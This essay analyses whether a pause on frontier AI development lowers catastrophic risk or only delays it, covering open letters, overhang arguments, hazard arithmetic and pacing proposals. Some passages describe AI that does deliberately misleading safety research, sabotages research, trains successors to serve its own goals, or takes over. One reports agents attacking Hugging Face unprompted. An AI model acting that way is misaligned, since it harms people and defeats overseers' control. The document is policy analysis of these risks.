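# Whether pausing frontier AI development removes risk or only postpones it

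## What a pause would stop and what would continue

During a pause on frontier AI development, companies would temporarily stop building AI systems more capable than the best that exist. *Frontier* refers to those best systems and the work of surpassing them. A handful of companies do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Supporters want time for researchers to learn how to control the next systems and for governments to write rules for them. Critics answer that the same systems would arrive anyway, somewhat later and perhaps under worse conditions. The two sides disagree about whether the extra time would reduce or only postpone the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI or a disaster of comparable scale.

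Frontier systems improve partly because developers use more *compute*, the processing power of chips and data centres. Training uses a lot of compute because computers must adjust a system's billions of internal numbers until it performs well on huge amounts of data. Experiments also use compute, as does *inference*, which is running a finished system for customers. Systems also improve through *algorithmic progress*, better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A rule can stop large training runs while leaving the search for better methods almost untouched, which causes much of the confusion about pauses.

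### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The public argument dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

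The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than many people thought. Its signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. It suggests the amount of computation in a training run as a workable measure of which systems are "more powerful", and concedes that the new institutions the institute hoped for would take longer than six months to build.

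Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing among people who already thought AI dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers could not find one participant to argue for the six-month pause the letter proposed. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would stop nothing. Some participants preferred a pause just before dangerous systems became possible, or one that lasted until a regulator was ready. Others wanted a total stop, or no pause at all. David Manheim, who took part, was surprised at how misleading the terms were, because he thought many opponents were opposing something that supporters had not proposed. He also concluded that the two camps differed much more in their predictions than in their values, which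 is encouraging because predictions can be tested against evidence.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories.

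More than a thousand employees of frontier developers published the next letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", which means controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they named no threshold at which anyone should.

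According to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees wanted mechanisms for slowing development ready for later use, so people who disagreed about whether the time had come could all sign. Some reporters missed this distinction. A CNN story on ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the signatories were urging Washington to slow the pace of development. By thezvi's rough count, which uses LinkedIn figures for staff numbers, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the time of the post, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. The signatories were a minority, though they included many chief scientists and founders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By early August, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gave the number of signatures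 as 1,324.

The letter's vagueness helped it gain signatures but also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, thought it understated a danger that some experts rate at 90 percent or more. Company leaders became more specific in the autumn. On 30 November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause and asked for a slowdown, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

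### Four kinds of restriction

People have used "pause" for at least four policies, and they stop different things.

- A **pause** is a halt, for a stated time or until a stated condition is met, to developing AI systems more capable than the current best.
- A **slowdown** is continued development at a deliberately reduced pace.
- A **cap** limits the size of the largest training runs, usually by the compute they use, and leaves everything below the limit alone.
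- An **open-ended ban** prohibits systems beyond some level of capability and sets no date for its own end.

Pauses, caps and bans overlap. The 2023 request amounts to a six-month cap if the measure is training compute, because a developer with better methods could have built something stronger than GPT-4 without exceeding the limit. The 2025 statement describes a ban with two conditions for lifting it, which makes it a pause if one thinks those conditions can be met.

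The table shows the usual form of each policy. Individual proposals vary, most of all in the column on methods.

| | Large training runs | Research on methods | Chip production | Spending on AI | Customer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Frozen | Mostly continues, unless the rule covers it | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Slowdown | Fewer, smaller or later | Continues with less compute or weaker AI help | Continues | Continues | Continues |
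| Cap | Frozen above the limit | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Open-ended ban | Frozen | Frozen in strict versions | Restricted in strict versions | Falls for frontier work | Existing systems usually continue |

Developers can use any progress made during a pause as soon as it ends. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2023 debate, a simple pause would not slow hardware progress, and would slow algorithmic progress only slightly, by leaving researchers fewer large systems on which to test ideas. The unused chips and methods that accumulate during the pause are called an *overhang*. If developers apply them at once when the pause ends, the result is a *rebound*, in which progress is faster than it would have been at the same level of capability without a pause.

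A recent case suggests that the unfrozen inputs can matter a great deal. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks from November 2026. Smaller-scale research continued, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that a delay of this kind pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland suspects that the forecasting model behind this estimate runs slightly low, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but progress plainly continues when only one kind of training run stops.

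Stricter designs close more of the gaps. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, set out several in August 2026. The simplest, from *How to pace the US frontier*, would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They would keep their revenue but have no compute left for training or experiments. Companies could still generate and store training data beforehand, and human engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

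The group's slowdown proposals restrict the same inputs less severely. One would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making systems more capable. Safety research often also improves capabilities, and the group assumes that this adds the equivalent of another 5 percent of compute. Another proposal doesn't limit compute but lets companies use an AI model in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

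The campaign group PauseAI proposes the broadest pause. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls for a pause with no end date, lasting until there is broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. The pause would include relevant improvements in chips and methods. It would cover large, general models with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute. It would also cover any general model that its developer expects to exceed GPT-4, because better methods could produce a dangerous system small enough to fall below the size limits. PauseAI acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and that inspectors can trace hardware far more easily than software.

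Under a policy of delayed release, laboratories keep building at full speed but hold finished models back from the public for longer while testing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes this from pacing because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before.

### Hazard and cumulative hazard

To compare these policies one needs a way to add up danger over time. *Hazard* is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Cumulative hazard*, written H, is the hazard added up over a period. The probability of catastrophe in that period is

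P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. Take a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. Then H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113, or about 11 percent. The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because each month's danger applies only to the cases in which the world got through the months before it. At low values P and H nearly coincide. At high values they separate, and P never reaches 100 percent however large H grows.

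Hazards from separate sources add up just as hazards from separate months do. As an example of a rule that governments could enforce, the AI Futures Project mentions a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month for each company. If three companies each ran exactly at that limit for a year, their combined hazard would be H = 0.36, which is about a 30 percent probability of existential catastrophe.

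The group also gives illustrative figures for the whole transition from AI that automates programming to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though it says it is highly uncertain about the speed and difficulty behind them. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which is narrower than catastrophe as defined above, is 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under regulation of risk in the United States. In cumulative hazard, that is a drop from 1.39 to 0.51. It is also unclear when a takeover should count as having happened. A company's chief executive might lose the ability to switch off a data centre long before anyone dies, and by the time the disaster is unmistakable, governments may no longer have the power to intervene.

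### Four possible results

Suppose that without a pause, dangerous systems would arrive in month 24 and have a 20 percent chance of ever causing a catastrophe. Then suppose that development is paused for the first 12 months. All the numbers are invented. Each character in the timelines is one month: "=" marks the pause, "-" development, and "X" the arrival of dangerous systems. The percentage is the chance that these systems ever cause a catastrophe.

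```
No pause              ------------------------X              20%
Same risk, later      ============------------------------X  20%
Same risk, rebound    ============----------------X          20%
Lower risk for good   ============--------------------X      12%
Higher risk           ============--------------X            28%
```

- **Same risk, later.** Dangerous systems arrive in month 36, and people are no better prepared for them than they would have been in month 24.
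- **Same risk, rebound.** Developers make up most of the lost time, so the *net delay*, which is how much later a given capability arrives once the rebound is counted, comes to 4 months out of the 12.
- **Lower risk for good.** Safety research or new institutions make the systems less dangerous when they do arrive, and the benefit outlasts the pause.
- **Higher risk.** Progress after the pause is too fast for anyone to test systems properly, or less careful developers have caught up, and the hazard ends up above its old level.

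A one-year pause that only postponed the danger would still have some value, because everyone would have another year before it arrived. But it would also delay whatever medicine and science the systems would have produced.

Net delay and risk can change independently. In the example, the pause that lowers risk for good delays dangerous systems by 8 months, which is less than the delay from the pause that only postpones risk. A pause followed by a complete rebound could in principle still have a large benefit, if researchers had learned enough in the meantime. The result also depends on the period measured. At month 24, the pause would appear to have worked in all four cases, because dangerous systems have not yet arrived in any of them. Over the whole path, cumulative hazard stays at 0.22 when the pause only postpones risk, with or without a rebound. It falls to 0.13 when the pause lowers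 risk for good and rises to 0.33 in the remaining case.

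## The case that a pause postpones risk or increases it

People who expect a pause to leave the world no safer, or less safe, usually reason like this:

1. Chips, data centres and methods keep improving during a pause.
2. When the pause ends, developers apply these improvements together, and capability jumps.
3. A jump leaves people less time to observe each generation of systems and correct its faults.
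4. So a pause leaves the risk of catastrophe where it was, or raises it.

Researchers may learn something during a pause that makes later systems safer. The argument that a pause only postpones risk or increases it therefore works only if the jump in capabilities after the pause adds at least as much risk as the research removes.

In an invented example, dangerous systems have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of about 0.22. If safety research during a pause lowers the hazard by 0.08 and nothing else changes, the risk falls to about 13 percent. If faster progress after the pause then adds 0.03 to the hazard, the risk is about 16 percent, so the pause still helps. The pause increases risk only if faster progress adds more than 0.08. If it adds 0.12, for instance, the risk rises to about 23 percent.

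*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay drafted in August 2023, objects that people who warn about overhangs often don't make clear whether they think a pause would be harmful on balance or just less helpful than a simple estimate suggests. The second claim is much easier to defend and is compatible with supporting a pause.

### How a pause could end in a jump

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written for the debate that Ben West hosted, AI researcher Nora Belrose made the stronger claim that a pause was likely to increase risk. She thought an imperfect pause would probably create a large hardware overhang, which would raise catastrophic risk more than the extra safety research would lower it. She gave no figure for either effect.

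Her case starts with hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy in graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use all of that extra speed as soon as the pause ended. At the same rate, though, a one-year pause would make systems only about 1.3 times faster, so for short pauses the argument depends on rising spending or better methods.

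Whether unused chips lead to a sudden jump in AI progress depends on how the pause ends. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute causes rapid progress later only if governments lift it suddenly or developers evade it. Developers must also then be able to make up most of the progress they lost. If progress resumes at its old speed, a one-year pause only delays it by a year. The essay predicts that developers would catch up partway, in part because they learn from each training run how to do the next larger one.

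Belrose expected a pause to end hastily because some countries would stay outside it, and their progress would limit how long the participants could maintain it. As those countries caught up, political pressure to lift the restrictions would grow, making it hard to keep to a careful schedule for lifting them. In the mathematical model of pause agreements in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that starts six months behind overtakes a paused leader after about 12 months. Belrose added that even lifting the restrictions gradually would only reduce the problem, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

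Critics replied in the discussion of Belrose's essay that nobody was proposing a temporary halt followed by the removal of every limit. They wanted a stopgap while governments built a lasting international system. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that the lasting system will follow. Her argument depends on the pause ending before anything replaces it. Both sides seem to agree that such a pause would be bad, but they disagree about how likely it is.

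Belrose also made two predictions that are in tension. She expected work to move to countries outside the pause, and she expected capability to jump when the pause ended. The more work continues elsewhere, the more chance the rest of the world has to watch stronger systems arrive gradually. A jump would surprise everyone only if nearly everyone had obeyed the pause. Belrose could answer that these are separate dangers, and that governments would face one or the other depending on how well the pause worked. But governments shouldn't then give both full weight.

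Some of what Belrose took for granted about pause proposals has changed. In 2023 most of them left out hardware. She notes in a footnote to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, another copy of her essay, that PauseAI accepted hardware restrictions might eventually be necessary but kept them out of its main proposal. PauseAI's current plan covers relevant improvements in chips and methods. If governments adopted and enforced such a plan, developers would have far fewer of these improvements to apply when the pause ended. But Belrose was writing about the pauses that governments would realistically adopt, and a campaign group's plan is weak evidence about those.

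Anthropic's delay of pretraining in November 2026 supports her narrower point that when a pause stops one kind of work, other work continues.

### Why a jump would be dangerous

Belrose was mainly worried about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. She argued that nobody gets a complex system exactly right the first time. Developers have to see how it behaves, choose a correction and apply it in time. If each new system is only a little more capable than the last, they can use well-tested older systems to help check it. In a *fast takeoff*, where one or a few systems suddenly become far more capable, the new system might outmatch its developers and all the older systems they trust. She thought "almost all the catastrophic misalignment risk" came from fast takeoffs, though she also thought moderately sudden progress was riskier than smooth progress.

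She could quote people who shared her concern about having only one chance but disagreed with her about nearly everything else. Nate Soares compared safe AI to a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to limit the number of situations in which developers must succeed on the first try.

The rest of society also needs time to learn from living with weaker AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a world that has paused will have had less opportunity to do so when the explosive advances come.

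Still, less time for correction doesn't by itself increase the total danger, because a faster transition is also shorter. Suppose a transition takes 12 months with a hazard of 1 percent a month, so that H = 0.12. At twice the speed, it takes six months. If the monthly hazard also doubles, H is again 0.12. If it triples, H rises to 0.18, and if it doesn't change, H falls to 0.06. The overhang argument therefore holds only if the monthly hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out. Belrose's account of feedback is a reason to expect that. If developers need three months to notice and fix a fault, and the next generation arrives after two, doubling the speed may much more than double the monthly hazard. But this depends on how long corrections take, and she offered no estimate.

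She also assumed that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. She had some evidence for this in 2023. Additional training compute brought steadily smaller gains in capability, and a new analysis had found that language model abilities that seemed to appear suddenly looked gradual under better measures. Neither finding covers AI systems that do AI research themselves, which *Pacing the Frontier* warned in 2026 could soon make progress too fast to control.

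Insiders made this forecast, and they may be wrong. If they are right, it weakens her assumption about the normal path but not her fear of sudden progress. Her argument compares pausing with continuing at a pace that gives developers time to correct their mistakes. If development without a pause is already too fast for that, a pause can make things worse only by leading to even faster progress.

### Why safety research might achieve little in a pause

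Belrose had another objection to pausing that would apply even if capability never jumped. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Users could still trick it into harmful answers, but she attributed this to a lack of robustness rather than a failure of alignment, since people can be manipulated too. On that view, more time with GPT-4 would have taught researchers very little.

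Belrose concluded that alignment research might not flourish if capabilities research stopped, because many recent alignment techniques had made models more capable as well as better behaved. Developers had learned to turn raw language models into useful assistants through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers were also starting to use AI systems to criticise and correct other AI systems.

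Belrose was optimistic partly because developers can correct a neural network directly. They can read and change every number inside it, which nobody can do with a human brain, and training adjusts those numbers towards whatever behaviour scores well. Belrose claimed that training would almost surely make a secret plan to kill people less likely, because such a plan doesn't help a model earn good ratings. But training rewards good behaviour in the situations it covers, and Belrose agreed in the comments that the open question is whether that behaviour carries over to new ones. She thought the evidence from language models was encouraging.

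As a historical test, she pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Safety researchers had no system resembling a general intelligence to study, so they mostly worked on theory, which she judged useless or even misleading. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions. The comparison seems weak to me as an argument about pauses in general, because researchers would still have every existing model to study. The early theory could also have failed for a more pessimistic reason, that alignment is very hard.

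The objection holds only if researchers have little left to learn from the models that exist when the pause begins. Belrose could argue this about GPT-4 because she thought it was already about as aligned as it could be. Developers have since built stronger systems, which researchers could study during a pause that began today, so her argument would need new support for those systems. It is also in tension with her claim that existing models would keep getting more capable during a pause, as cheaper hardware let them generate and check more ideas. If they did, researchers would have something new to study.

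Matthew Barnett, who had also argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, made a related argument in 2025 that does not depend on an overhang. He estimated a roughly 4 percent chance that AI would directly cause human extinction within 30 years, a narrower outcome than catastrophe as defined here. He was very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully change that figure, because he doubted that much productive safety research would happen during it. He thought useful safety research depends on a continuing exchange between developing the technology and using it widely, which a pause interrupts. He also thought more theoretical research had contributed almost nothing to making existing systems safe.

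Barnett's argument depends on the claim that safety research stalls when development does. It doesn't require progress to be faster after the pause than before. Most pauses would let customers keep using existing systems, so people would still discover faults in ordinary use. The argument therefore holds only if those discoveries have little value until developers can build the lessons into a more capable system and release it. This may be true of only some faults. Ryan Greenblatt replied that very fast progress would itself disrupt the feedback that safety research needs.

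Even if Barnett is right about research, that only means a pause leaves the risk unchanged. To show that a pause is a bad idea, he also has to show that it has drawbacks. He named two, that people would wait longer for the benefits of AI and that governments might need dangerous powers to enforce the rules. These drawbacks count for more given his low estimate of the risk, because a pause can't remove more than the 4 percentage points he estimated.

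In the discussion of her essay, Belrose put existential risk from technical alignment failures at 1 to 2 percent, and the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent. With those estimates, the risk of tyranny is enough to reject a pause, regardless of the size of any overhang. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 30 percent could accept her estimate for tyranny and find the choice much closer.

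### Pausing too early or for too long

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many concern cheating, military secrecy or the powers needed for enforcement, and one is that a temporary pause might become permanent. He doesn't assign them probabilities. He still thinks a short pause could be valuable once the most advanced systems are nearly ready to deploy. Several of the ways he lists are about timing, and they rely on quite different premises.

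If a pause came too early, people would see no benefit, conclude that it had been pointless, and be less willing to pause again when it would be useful. This could happen even if AI progress after the pause were smooth. The argument holds only if a later pause would be more valuable and the early one reduces public willingness to pause instead of increasing it. But an early pause could also make the next one easier by giving governments practice in inspecting data centres. Bostrom sees a similar danger in warnings that governments ignore. If no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warnings, although a 20 percent risk of catastrophe would usually pass without one.

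A pause might also prolong the world's exposure to systems that already exist. Bostrom worries that AI not far below human level could help more people make biological weapons, or could destabilise politics enough to start a major war. If such systems carried a hazard of 0.2 percent a month, an extra year with them would add 0.024 to H. But the pause adds this risk only if more advanced AI would have reduced the danger, for example by helping to defend against new weapons. Otherwise, the world faces the same hazard from existing systems with or without a pause. The argument therefore holds only if existing systems are dangerous and more advanced ones would reduce that danger by more than any new danger they bring.

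In Bostrom's most extreme case, a pause lasts until dangerous systems can run on consumer hardware, which governments can't realistically monitor the way they can a few large data centres. Belrose had similarly expected enforcement to become harder as training hardware grew cheaper and smaller. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to just under 6 after two years of full compliance.

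A pause could fail without being lifted, because technology could advance beyond what the rules can control. A careful plan for ending the pause would not prevent this. Such a failure would require chips and methods to keep improving and enforcement to depend on the size of the computers involved. A pause that also froze chips and methods would avoid the problem if governments could enforce it, but they would then have to monitor research as well as data centres.

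## The case that delay removes risk

How dangerous an AI system is depends partly on what it can do and partly on how well its developers understand it. If developers reached the same level of capability with a much better understanding, the systems would be less dangerous, and the benefit would last because the research would still be available after a pause ended. People who expect a pause to remove risk rely mostly on this argument and care much less about when the systems arrive.

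Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a simple version of the argument. Making AI safe takes time, and if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, humanity loses control or dies. Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do much of the safety research, but they would need time for it too. He criticizes some opponents of restraint for opposing it even though they admit it might be necessary for survival, which he says amounts to planning to die if it is. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

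The gain depends on what people do during the pause as well as on its length. Suppose a pause lasts D months and the net delay is N months. Because of the rebound, developers take D − N fewer months to get from today's systems to dangerous ones, and researchers lose those months of work. If researchers learn at rate p during the pause and would have learned at rate q in the lost months, their extra knowledge when dangerous systems arrive is

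K = pD − q(D − N)

This example measures knowledge in months of ordinary safety research and assumes a 12-month pause with a net delay of 4 months. If researchers learn at the ordinary rate throughout, K = 12 − 8 = 4, so their gain equals the net delay. If companies move people and compute into safety research, and it goes three times as fast during the pause, K = 36 − 8 = 28. If research stays at the ordinary rate during the pause, but the 8 lost months would have been twice as productive because researchers would have had stronger systems to study, K = 12 − 16 = −4. Researchers then know less than they would have without a pause, which is roughly what Belrose expected. Dangerous systems arrive four months late in all three cases.

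### A two-year pause at the right moment

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made a more specific case in 2025 in reply to Matthew Barnett, who doubted that a one-year pause would achieve much. Greenblatt proposed a two-year pause that would start at a particular point and only under certain conditions.

He starts from the forecast that once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, they might produce systems far beyond human ability in less than a year, possibly less than four months. Humans could not do the necessary safety research at that speed, so they would have to hand it over to the AI systems almost at once, with very little time to find out whether those systems could be trusted with it. Experience with weaker systems might not carry over, and some of the work would be open-ended, with answers that no human could directly check.

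Greenblatt guesses that only 3 to 20 percent of the effort in those months would go into relevant alignment research if nobody intervened, and for his comparison he uses a few months at 7 percent. He would instead hold general capability for two years at about the point where AI systems can do all the safety work, and put perhaps 70 percent of the effort into alignment. That would give researchers about ten times as long, with about ten times the share of effort.

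Multiplied together, these come to about a hundred times as much alignment work. The multiple depends heavily on what developers would have done without the pause. If they would have spent four months on the transition and put 20 percent of their effort into alignment, the pause would produce roughly twenty times as much work. Greenblatt expects some benefit from earlier research too, but that research was not accelerated by AI and might not apply to the new systems.

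He puts the risk of misaligned AI takeover at about 30 percent, and estimates that such a pause would cut it by around half, or maybe by a third, to roughly 15 or 20 percent. He defines takeover as an AI seizing a large fraction of power without its developers intending it, which differs somewhat from catastrophe as defined here. He thinks a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a year's delay.

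These are personal guesses, but they don't assume that safety research is very effective. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases. If each cut the risk by the same proportion, each would need to cut it by only about 29 percent to halve the total risk, or about 18 percent to reduce it by a third. Someone who expects steeply diminishing returns from extra research could still accept Greenblatt's estimate. Barnett can't, because he expects a pause to produce hardly any useful research.

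Greenblatt's design meets part of that objection. Companies could keep putting existing systems to use, and might even make them cheaper and faster.

One weakness of the plan is that AI would do much of the two years' alignment research before anyone had established that the AI was trustworthy. If the systems did careless or deliberately misleading work, humans might not notice, and a hundred times as much research could be worth far less than it appears. A pause at least gives people more time to check the work.

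Greenblatt wants the pause only in some cases. He suggested forecasting how quickly AI was speeding up its own development, then slowing progress only as much as necessary to keep at least two and a half years between AI that matches human researchers and AI far beyond human ability. Slowing down would be unnecessary if the gap would be longer anyway. It would also be unnecessary if developers already had alignment methods reliable enough to hand the work over safely at once, which he doubts. He acknowledges that these criteria would be hard to define precisely and that the plan would be hard to carry out.

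Barnett also feared that enforcing a pause would concentrate power. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed slowdown would more likely spread power, at least if progress would otherwise be very fast, because a small group that controlled rapidly improving AI could take over before anyone else had time to respond. He expects a slowdown to reduce concentration in this way much more than enforcing it for one or two years would increase it. This comparison supports a slowdown only if the enforcers give up their powers afterwards.

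### What a rebound would have to cancel

Supporters of delay can accept that progress would be faster after a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calls this rebound a second-order effect because it happens only as a consequence of the delay. Second-order effects are sometimes larger than the direct effect, but the essay presumes that the direct effect of a pause is larger until people who claim otherwise work through the trade-offs of a particular proposal.

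The essay gives several reasons for that presumption. If dangerous systems would have arrived during the pause, the delay gains time whatever happens later. A pause would also reduce demand for most of what drives progress, so companies would invest less in chips, data centres and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missing steps have to happen in order, so developers couldn't complete them all at once when the pause ended.

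A rebound also removes only as much research time as it cuts from the approach to dangerous AI. Greenblatt expects the last stretch to take only a few months anyway, so a rebound after his pause could remove only those months. If the stretch would have taken four months, and developers complete it instantly after a two-year pause, researchers lose four months and gain twenty-four. Each lost month would have to be worth six months of research during the pause to cancel the gain, even before counting the larger share of effort that Greenblatt wants for alignment. A rebound could do more damage if progress would otherwise have been slow, as Belrose expected in 2023.

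The essay treats a hardware shortage in 2023 as strong evidence against a sudden jump. Commenters weren't convinced, and one calculated that after a three-year pause, developers could start a training run 32,000 times larger than before. He multiplied 64 for better chips by 64 for better methods and 8 for higher spending. For chips, he assumed three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last. At the rate Belrose used, chips would improve only about 2.3 times, so the training run would be about 1,200 times larger. That is still an enormous jump, if his other two guesses are right.

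Demand for chips also might not fall, because customers would keep using existing models. Another commenter thought a pause that stopped only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place. The essay allows for a sharper jump if a pause holds back one input while everything else continues at the old speed. Its reply therefore works better for broad pauses than for a simple cap on training runs.

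### Proposals to gain a year or two

The AI Futures Project proposed four options for the United States in August 2026. It would start with the simplest and then choose either the second or the third.

1. A halt, with all compute serving customers. The group regards this as a stopgap.
2. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. If the shares stay fixed, most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability.
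3. A minimum age for the models that companies use in AI research. This slows progress more at high levels of capability. It also delays the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals.
4. A limit on the existential risk from each company, which independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate.

The group prefers to spend time at high levels of capability for much the same reasons as Greenblatt. Smarter AI can do more of the safety research, and moving too fast is more dangerous at that stage. The fourth option could allow this, since companies could advance quickly as long as they showed that doing so was safe. They would also have a reason to adopt safer but less efficient methods. The August proposal called this the best regime in theory, but warned that it would need competent assessors and that companies would pressure them.

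By November, writers on the group's blog were more doubtful. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considered rules that would bar a company from deploying a model until it convinces auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape control. He argued that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors under commercial pressure might then approve unsafe models. Rivals could also steal dangerous methods from a company that never deployed a dangerous model.

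Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would add about a year before the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up a more lasting policy.

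Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about a short delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He asked companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

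Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive much, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. He now considers the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety researchers would have plenty to study during a pause today. Amodei has good access to the evidence, though he also runs a company that wants to keep building these systems.

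Two developments had made slowing down seem more urgent to Amodei. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as this one, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

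According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to use the extra time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing and more careful operations. In his September essay, he doesn't estimate how much each would reduce the risk.

It is also unclear where the extra year or two would come from. In November, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are uncertain medians from a forecasting model. They suggest that the waiting period alone would gain less than half a year, though Amodei would let an agency lengthen it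 substantially and also proposed other measures.

### Plan A: ten years instead of one

An international agreement could gain much more time. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

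In Plan A, development continues slowly under an agreement that each side can verify. Co-author Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *First look* that the transition would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that outsiders can check their work.

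In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with Kokotajlo about his plan to pause AI development in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. By then, developers are supposed to have strong systems for controlling AI, in which independently trained models monitor one another and hostile teams keep testing the defences. They would also have used interpretability and better training to make the expert-level systems honest and cooperative, though this would not guarantee good behaviour in every situation.

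Vast numbers of these systems would then work on alignment, to try to design AI that humans can understand much better or even prove safe. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Plan A uses Greenblatt's idea of pausing when AI can do the safety research, but allows years for the research to succeed.

Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and he expects that people won't solve it in time. The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

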